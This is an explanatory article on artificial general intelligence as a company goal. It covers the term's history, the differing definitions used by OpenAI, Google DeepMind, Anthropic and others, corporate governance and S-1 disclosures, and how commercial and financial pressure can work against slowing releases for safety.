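# Artificial general intelligence as a company goal, and the commercial pressure on those who pursue it

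## What AGI means and how companies came to aim at it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work, including work its makers never prepared it for. Most earlier AI programs did one job, such as playing chess or translating documents. Several of the leading AI companies say their purpose is to build AGI. In its briefing *AGI*, METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that have announced that they intend to build it. Most of these companies pay for the work by selling AI products and raising money from investors.

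Specialists have never agreed on exactly what AGI means. Wang and Goertzel, two computer scientists who helped found AGI research, wrote in an introduction to the field that defining AGI was part of the research.

### Generality and level of ability

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrast general intelligence with "narrow AI", their name for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. A general program could solve complex problems in many different areas. Wang and Goertzel also required the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. This condition is harder to meet, because a program that combined a thousand separate skills might still fail at a new task.

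How well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can attempt, though people often confuse the two. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with a pocket calculator and the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word in a text. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, because it can do nothing else. The early language models were barely articulate, yet they were general because a user could ask them to attempt almost anything that can be put into words.

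*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, turned this distinction into a grid of breadth against skill. It rated general systems by the level they reach on most mental tasks, so a model can excel at a few tasks and still rank low overall. The paper's examples date from September 2023, and models have improved a great deal since.

| Level | Skill compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
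|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, the voice assistant | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the writing checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
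| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Much of the public argument over whether AGI has already arrived comes down to which side of this grid the speaker has in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued in 2023 that it had. The language models of that year could discuss any topic, work in dozens of languages and pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Those models also invented court cases and botched simple sums, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated these as flaws in a general system, much as the first general-purpose computer was slow and still a general-purpose computer. Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, later reached a similar verdict in a *Nature* commentary, which the philosophy site Daily Nous reported in *Is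 Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential but argued that a system must also be competent. Being able to write code, for example, is not enough if nobody can rely on the code. Fortune (2026) described a scheme from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues for scoring how close models are to AGI. It divides intelligence into ten domains taken from psychologists' research on people. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

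By September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that AGI might have arrived, or might be about to arrive, with a model called Astra. Researchers who had used the term for decades were unconvinced, for different reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows. He was objecting more to how the system learns than to what it can do. Ben Goertzel had tried Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster. Some psychologists reject the idea of AGI altogether. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that different mental abilities trade off against each other, so no single general intelligence exists in people or machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* she calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

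Gopnik's objection is serious for anyone who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity. It is less serious for a definition based on tasks, since a system with many distinct abilities could still do most of what people do. But a task-based definition requires choosing which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, and how good is good enough. No fact about a model settles those choices, and a company that has tied promises or contracts to the arrival of AGI has a stake in how they are made.

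### From a paper on war to a research field

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which examines how future technologies might affect the military balance between states. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". These systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

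Gubrud worried about an arms race. People limit how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Removing them from factories and command posts would remove those limits. Rivals of roughly equal strength would then feel pressure to start arming first. The fear that competition would push AGI forward faster than anyone could safely handle is as old as the term, although the competitors he had in mind were governments.

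The phrase became popular through the title of a later book rather than through that paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. They had been calling it "Real AI" and expected that to annoy people. Goertzel emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The title seems to have changed in stages. When Voss (2002) published the chapter *Essentials of general intelligence* online that August, the forthcoming book was still called *Real AI*, with the new phrase in its subtitle. Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the phrase first.

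This was an unfashionable area of computer science. After a series of grand projects failed, mainstream researchers had spent decades moving towards specialised problems, where they could show results. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated work on general intelligence like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online guide that Wang still updates, records a first workshop in 2006 with around 40 people, a conference series from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Many in this group saw AGI as the original ambition of AI, with a "G" added because specialists had taken over the old name.

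Researchers disagreed about what "general" meant. On one reading, an AGI can solve every problem that people can solve. Wang and Goertzel preferred to say that no kind of problem is in principle beyond an AGI that has had the right experience. Their definition makes learning central and leaves open how much the system can do at any given time. Companies have mostly adopted the human comparison, which is easier to explain and to sell. It also turns AGI from a research programme, which can run for generations without a winner, into a threshold of human performance that an organisation can set a date for and reach before others do.

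### The companies

Shane Legg is part of the link between the research community and the companies. He had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company, now Google DeepMind, says its aim from the start was "building general AI systems". In 2015 a group including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for the good of humanity as a whole. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to do safety research on powerful models and to build such models themselves. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and cofounded Safe Superintelligence, a startup that, according to *MIT Technology Review* as quoted by Mind Matters, wants to work out how to avoid or control an AGI that goes rogue.

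The name of that last company reflects a change in the goal. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

### What the money buys

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence, and its costs differ from those of an ordinary software firm. Its largest cost is computing. To train a model, engineers run many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. They need more chips to test ideas beforehand, and still more to answer customers' questions afterwards. The chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, some of it for cooling. The lab also has to pay researchers whom its rivals want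 to hire. It must pay much of this before it knows whether the new model will be good or whether anyone will buy it.

OpenAI's estimate of how much money it needed grew quickly. When the founders announced the laboratory in OpenAI (2015), donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of that over the next few years. They said that not needing a financial return would let researchers concentrate on doing good. By 2019 OpenAI's purpose was the same, but it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and it set up a for-profit arm to raise the money from investors.

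### Whom a company must serve

When outsiders invest on that scale, it matters whom the company's directors are legally bound to serve. Directors owe a *fiduciary duty* to the company and its shareholders, which is a legal duty to act in their interest instead of the directors' own. Directors have wide freedom to decide what is good for the business, including spending on safety, but they must be able to connect their decisions to the shareholders' benefit.

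A *nonprofit* has no shareholders. It can charge for its services and run a surplus, but it cannot pay that surplus to owners, and its directors must pursue the charitable purpose in its founding documents. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's critique of OpenAI's restructuring, stresses that this duty is legally enforceable and puts the public ahead of investors. In the United States, a state's attorney general usually enforces it. OpenAI's 2018 charter says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Because humanity cannot sue, that sentence has legal force only to the extent that an attorney general, or someone else with standing, can hold the directors to a charitable purpose with much the same meaning.

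The *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, stands between these two. It is a for-profit company whose shareholders can receive dividends and sell their shares, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose written into the company's charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who give up some profit for the purpose, but does much less to compel them to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where a large share of American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the balancing; members of the public cannot. Courts also generally accept any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one a sensible person could defend.

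An *S-1* is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company must disclose its accounts, its main risks, who controls the votes and what it plans to do with the money. Investors can sue over serious falsehoods or omissions, so a company with a public mission has to explain how that mission could cost shareholders money, which makes its S-1 unusually informative.

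### Building it, building it first, and making it go well

The phrase "the goal of AGI" can refer to at least three goals, which people often treat as one: building AGI, building it before anyone else, and ensuring that it benefits everyone, whoever builds it. If a rival lab built a safe AGI next year and shared the gains widely, a company that wanted AGI to benefit everyone would have achieved its goal, while a company that wanted to be first would have failed. A company that only wanted to build an AGI could keep working on its own.

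OpenAI most clearly separates the goal of building AGI from the goal of making it beneficial. Its charter gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to bring about that outcome, so building AGI was a means to the mission. Years later, when OpenAI explained its changes of wording, it still described the benefit as the mission and "attempting to build safe AGI" as the main way to achieve it (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

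OpenAI also wrote in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, since advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This argument has merit, because the people who build the most capable models see the dangers early, can test remedies on those models, and get a hearing from governments. But staying on the cutting edge means keeping up with whoever is ahead, which costs billions. An organisation that wants AGI to turn out well can end up competing hard for chips, staff and customers without anyone deciding to change its mission.

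The charter warned of part of this danger, a competitive race in the last stretch before AGI with too little time for safety precautions. *Planning for AGI and beyond* again referred to OpenAI's pledge to help other organisations with safety at that stage instead of racing them. The company's more recent language ties the public's benefit more closely to its own products. *Our principles*, from April 2026, keeps the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity and adds that OpenAI wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". That may be a good way to spread the benefits, but a company with a product to sell would want it anyway, so growth in the number of users cannot by itself show which motive is at work.

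Investors own part of one particular company. If a competitor builds AGI and the whole world is better off, they may still lose everything they put in. Their money supports that company's effort to build AGI, and usually to build it first, far more directly than it supports a good outcome that someone else brings about. Customers who have built businesses on a lab's models want the next model on time. What happens to the aim of making AGI go well once investors and customers depend on the company that holds it?

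## How the companies' documents define AGI

An outsider has to know what a company means by AGI to check whether it has kept its promises about it. The companies define the term quite differently, and some have written several definitions. OpenAI's wording has mattered most, because OpenAI built both its mission and its largest contract around AGI.

### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system can do, so a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking in a human way. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered this an advantage when they compared nine definitions in 2023. But almost every phrase in the definition requires a judgment, and the charter does not specify who makes it.

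The charter does not specify how much a system must do without human help to count as "highly autonomous". A system that drafts contracts all day but needs a lawyer to start each job and check the result does not qualify, while one that runs a legal department for a month unsupervised does. The charter sets no threshold between the two, such as a number of hours or a limit on how often a person may step in. It is also unclear whether the system must actually work alone or only be able to. If it must actually work alone, a very capable system would not count as AGI while a cautious company kept it under close supervision.

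Even the word "systems" matters, because engineers wrap a model in other software before anyone uses it, and that software can affect how well it performs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

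The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level. Beating the average adult at preparing a company's tax return is easy, since most adults have never tried, but beating the average accountant is harder, and beating the best one is harder still. The charter also doesn't specify whether outperforming people means doing better work or doing it faster and more cheaply. The difference matters because many employers would accept a slightly worse report at a hundredth of the price.

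"Most" presumably means more than half, but the result depends on whether one counts jobs, tasks, hours or wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, also notes that the charter does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. The date of the comparison matters too. Most labour in 1800 was farm labour, so by the standards of that time, tractors and harvesters would have gone a long way towards "most". And if AI makes bookkeeping nearly free, bookkeepers' wages shrink as a share of the economy while the work that AI cannot do takes up more of it. A company that kept measuring its AI against the current economy could therefore stay very close to AGI for a long time without reaching it.

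The phrase "economically valuable work" excludes unpaid work such as raising your own children. Morris and colleagues were also unsure that economic value captures abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, although people do pay for novels and for chief executives who understand their staff. They also objected that a system creates economic value only when someone uses it. If the law barred an excellent AI doctor from practising, its economic value would be zero but its ability would be unchanged. They preferred to judge a system by what it could do.

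As written, the "economically valuable" work in OpenAI's charter includes plumbing and nursing, and a chatbot can do neither. Morris and colleagues suspected that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. But a staffing decision made three years after the charter is weak evidence of what its drafters meant.

OpenAI's "About" page describes AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording omits the charter's references to autonomy and work, along with the word "most". "Generally" might mean in most subjects or most of the time, and "smarter" has no agreed test. A system can also meet one definition but not the other. An adviser that never acted on its own could be generally smarter than people and still fail the charter's definition, while a large group of simple, dependable office programs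 might do most paid work without being smarter than anyone in a sense people would recognise.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI in levels rather than by a single threshold. A "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and an "Exceptional" one matches the 99th percentile. These percentiles count only people who already have the skill, so the bar is higher than it first looks. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

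The tasks are mental ones that people value in real life, whether or not anyone pays for them. To count as AGI, a system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general but is not required.

Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, but they placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional". If they are right, OpenAI set itself a much harder target than what most people mean by AGI. The placement is debatable, because someone who reads "outperform humans" as "do better than the typical worker" would put the charter's definition at "Competent".

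Morris and colleagues also declined to define "most" as a fixed share of tasks, saying only that the share a system must pass would be very high and probably short of 100%. Their grid classes every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this and, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, describes their objection. The objection is fair, because a system that can handle half of all office tasks is neither narrow, like a chess program, nor fully general.

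Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 to 5. At 0 a person does everything. At 1 the AI is a tool for small parts of a job, such as checking grammar. At 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work on request, such as summarising a stack of documents. At 3 the person and the AI collaborate as equals, at 4 the AI leads with a person's guidance, and at 5 it acts alone. A more skilled AI can workably be given more autonomy, and Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable only at around the "Exceptional" level. But a system's builders and users still choose how much autonomy to give it. Under this scheme a company could own an AGI and use it only as a tool, whereas OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

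Google DeepMind's AGI safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on "Exceptional AGI", the level at the 99th percentile. It considers it plausible that developers will build such powerful systems by 2030, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. The high level makes sense for a safety plan because Morris and colleagues had expected the most extreme dangers to emerge at "Exceptional" and above. Google DeepMind can plan for this level and still count weaker systems as AGI.

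*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the company's third measure, divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same private tests and plotting where the system falls among the people on each faculty, which produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single score. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a much less demanding standard than skilled adults on tasks that depend on training. The median lawyer, for example, would do far better on contract law than the median adult with a secondary education. Shane Legg is a co-author of all three papers, so their differences reflect their purposes more than rival camps inside the company. Google DeepMind still has more than one answer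 to whether a given system has reached human level.

### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to avoid the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it imprecise and said it carried science-fiction baggage. He wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he summarized as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and listed its properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, video, a keyboard and the internet. It can work on a task on its own for days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body but can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person,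 on separate jobs or together.

The number of copies and their speed are separate from how intelligent each copy is. Amodei included them because he was writing about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and the economy, which depends on the quantity of work as well as its quality. His standard for quality is also very high, so a system that matched ordinary office workers at everything they do would meet many definitions of AGI but not his definition of powerful AI.

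Anthropic's legal purpose includes neither term. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and select part of its board, Anthropic gave the purpose in its certificate of incorporation as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Because "advanced" has no threshold, the directors can apply the purpose to a model they are about to release without first arguing over whether it is AGI. But such a broad purpose gives outsiders little to measure the company against. The purpose includes developing advanced AI, whereas under OpenAI's charter, the company's mission is also fulfilled if its work helps someone else achieve it.

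### Superintelligence at Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other companies now aim at superintelligence, usually adding an adjective to the term but giving no test for whether they have achieved it. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with using superintelligence under central control to automate all valuable work. The letter describes how people would use the technology but gives little detail on how capable it must be.

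Mustafa Suleyman, who cofounded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in November 2025 of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and works on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. His earlier "Modern Turing Test", which Morris and colleagues discuss, was far more concrete. It would check whether an AI given $100,000 could turn it into $1 million within several months. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested 10% annual growth in world output as a test, which METR includes among its definitions of AGI.

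In September 2026 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all digital work on its own, meaning every task that does not require physically changing the world, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu. This standard is easier to check than one that covers "most" work, because a single task that people do better is enough to show that AI has not met it.

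### An outside attempt at a score

If companies choose their own definitions of AGI, one remedy is for someone else to build the test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It divides this standard into specific abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate.

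Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100% across ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. They divide each ability into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
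| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's page still listed scores for only the same two models, so there are none yet for the much stronger models of 2026.

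In the table, GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, which means it could not learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday unless other software kept notes for it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system without this ability can count as generally intelligent, given that the zero lowers its total by only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions the use of a plain average. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but multiplying the ten marks together would give it zero.

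This criticism affects the percentage more than the definition. Only 100% counts as AGI, so a zero in any area already rules a system out. But the equal weights distort how close a system seems to AGI. A score of 90% suggests that AGI is nearly here, even though the missing tenth might be the hardest part.

Hendrycks and colleagues test the basic abilities of an educated mind. They leave out physical skills and professional know-how, and they say that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Someone could pass every test and still be unable to do a tax accountant's job. Investors, and employees worried about their jobs, will probably care more about whether AI can do that kind of professional work.

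### One system under every definition

Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the wording of the definition. Suppose a system outperforms people at 75% of desk work, measured by wages, and desk work earns 60% of all wages. The system runs without supervision but does no physical work. On the tasks it can do, it outperforms the typical professional but not the best.

If a system outperforms people at 75% of desk work, measured by wages, and desk work earns 60% of all wages, the system outperforms people at work that earns 45% of all wages (0.75 × 0.60). That falls short of "most" if "economically valuable work" means all paid work, but the same system qualifies if the phrase means only desk work. To qualify on all wages, it would have to outperform people at more than 83% of desk work (50 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83).

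| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, counting all paid work | More than half of all wages | No, 45% |
| OpenAI's charter, counting desk work | More than half of desk wages | Yes, 75% |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | No stated test | Arguable either way |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Borderline: 75% may be too small a share |
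| Shah and colleagues' Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks | No |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Smarter than Nobel winners in most relevant fields | No |
| Anthropic's certificate | "Advanced AI" | Yes, as today's models probably are |
| Musk's yardstick | All digital work | No, a quarter is missing |
| Nadella's test | World output growing 10% a year | Unknown until businesses use it |
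| METR's working definition | The vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects | Probably not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Every ability of a well-educated adult | Unknown without their tests |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on a real claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another scorer might differ on the details. The answer is still very likely to depend on the definition, because the definitions measure different things.

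More evidence about the system would fill in some of the "unknown" rows, but it would not settle whether to count plumbers. Aguilera Briones therefore wants anyone judging a definition to ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the test later. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, and its contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, $100 billion in profits. A company can also benefit from either verdict. Declaring AGI early brings publicity and perhaps investment, while a company that loses rights or takes on duties when AGI arrives has reason to conclude that it has not arrived yet.

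### Is AGI a sound goal for research?

Some researchers conclude that the field should give up AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that people define AGI differently but use the same word, so they assume they share a goal and never debate whether it is a good one. They also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science, because almost any impressive result can pass for progress towards AGI if nobody has said what would count as failure.

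Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a goal can be widely adopted because of incentives or luck, without much scientific or social merit, and they give OpenAI's economic definition as an example. Defining intelligence as doing paid work is a choice about what matters, though it reads like a technical specification, and it is convenient for a company that sells automation. Few people get a say in that choice, since only very rich organisations can afford the computing to pursue AGI on this scale. Promising a tool that can do anything also lets its makers put off saying what it is for, which makes it hard to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather have many specific goals, chosen with more disciplines and more of the affected public.

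One answer is to define AGI better. Morris and colleagues note that human-level intelligence has been a guiding aim since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research, and they use levels to try to define it precisely. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work helps and that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids their objections. But they doubt a better definition would be enough, because AGI appeals largely by giving the whole field one grand aim, which is what they object to, and because the word carries so much hype that a careful definition in a research paper will not control how people use it.

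Another answer is that a vague aim can still guide research. Doctors pursue health without a precise definition of it, and Wang and Goertzel counted defining AGI as part of the research. People who set out to build general systems have also produced models that write software and prove theorems, and a committee choosing many specific goals might not have done so as quickly. Many of the faults that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, such as chasing high scores on popular tests, are also common in research that has nothing to do with AGI, so dropping the word would not fix them.

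AGI doesn't need a precise definition if it only names a general direction, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has begun to talk about it in roughly that way. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that he told reporters in September 2026 that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level concept. But a promise that takes effect when AGI is reached needs a definition precise enough to establish when that has happened. Doctors can do without a definition of health because no hospital has promised to change its ownership, or to start helping its competitors, once its patients are healthy. OpenAI made commitments of that kind about AGI, and if the term is vague, whoever interprets it decides when they apply.

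## Why selling AI and building AGI safely can conflict

A company can sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone and still lose money each time it acts cautiously. Nobody there has to be greedy or careless. The conflict follows from how frontier labs pay for their work:

1. Training a frontier model costs more than donors will give, so the company turns to investors.
2. Investors expect a return.
3. To earn one, the company needs products that people will pay for.
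4. A model soon falls behind newer ones, so the company has to release new models often.
5. If it holds a model back, rivals take its customers.
6. If it hurries and a model causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

Phone makers face the same pressure from investors, customers and rivals, but one that hurries mostly just makes bad phones and pays for the recall itself. An AI company bears nearly all the losses from a delay, while it would perhaps bear only a small part of the harm from an accident.

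The need for revenue has already changed what OpenAI sells. Altman once described advertising in ChatGPT as a last resort, but the company began showing adverts in February 2026 (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). New models also affect revenue within months. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's sales picked up in the third quarter of 2026 because of new models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents (cited in Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

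Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its S-1. Its success depends largely on having the best models, and it warns that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Someone would still bear the uninsured losses. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. The omission is normal because an S-1 exists to warn investors, but a share price also reflects investors' losses rather than other people's.

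### What the companies earn, lose and owe

Anthropic's latest figures come from its S-1, updated on 2 November 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so its figures come from press reports of documents it gave investors.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Revenue in the second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
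| The same, as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

The two revenue figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. "Adjusted" results also make both companies look better because they leave out the shares that staff receive as pay. At OpenAI, that pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Wall Street Journal. Including it would raise OpenAI's operating loss to about $13.5 billion.

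Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and the charge grew as the company became more valuable (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

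Anthropic's spending commitments are a better measure of the pressure on it than its losses. It has agreed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The amount due within 12 months is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is about $68 billion. The full commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion on computing that isn't included in the total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

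Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, although Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic has in effect promised its suppliers money from customers it has not yet won, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to SpaceX, a supplier that is also a competitor because it develops its own language models.

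Anthropic could easily survive a two-month delay. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and raised another $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But it is under pressure to keep growing fast enough to meet later bills and justify its share price.

OpenAI depends more on outsiders' money. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose over $40 billion a year before counting share-based pay. Altman has called a stock market listing the company's "most likely path" because it needs so much capital, according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In its April 2026 principles, OpenAI attributes buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to its belief in universal prosperity. That may well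 be sincere, but suppliers still expect to be paid and investors still expect a return.

### The price of waiting 60 days

A company could decide about a delay in a way that makes sense for its own finances but is bad for everyone else. In a made-up example, a firm worth $500 billion has a new model ready. Waiting 60 days for more safety work would cost it $3 billion in lost business, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's current sales over the same period. The wait would cut the chance of a $10 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%.

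Waiting lowers the chance of a $10 trillion loss by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 billion to the world on average (0.005 × $10 trillion). The firm can lose at most its own value, so the same reduction is worth only $2.5 billion to it (0.005 × $500 billion). That is less than the $3 billion cost of waiting, so the firm releases the model now.

| What changes | Cost of waiting to the firm | Benefit to the firm | Benefit to the world | Does the firm wait? |
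|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3bn | $2.5bn | $50bn | No |
| Rivals wait too, so fewer customers leave | $1bn | $2.5bn | $50bn | Yes |
| The safety work cuts the risk to 0.3% | $3bn | $3.5bn | $70bn | Yes |
| The risk falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | $3bn | $0.25bn | $5bn | No |
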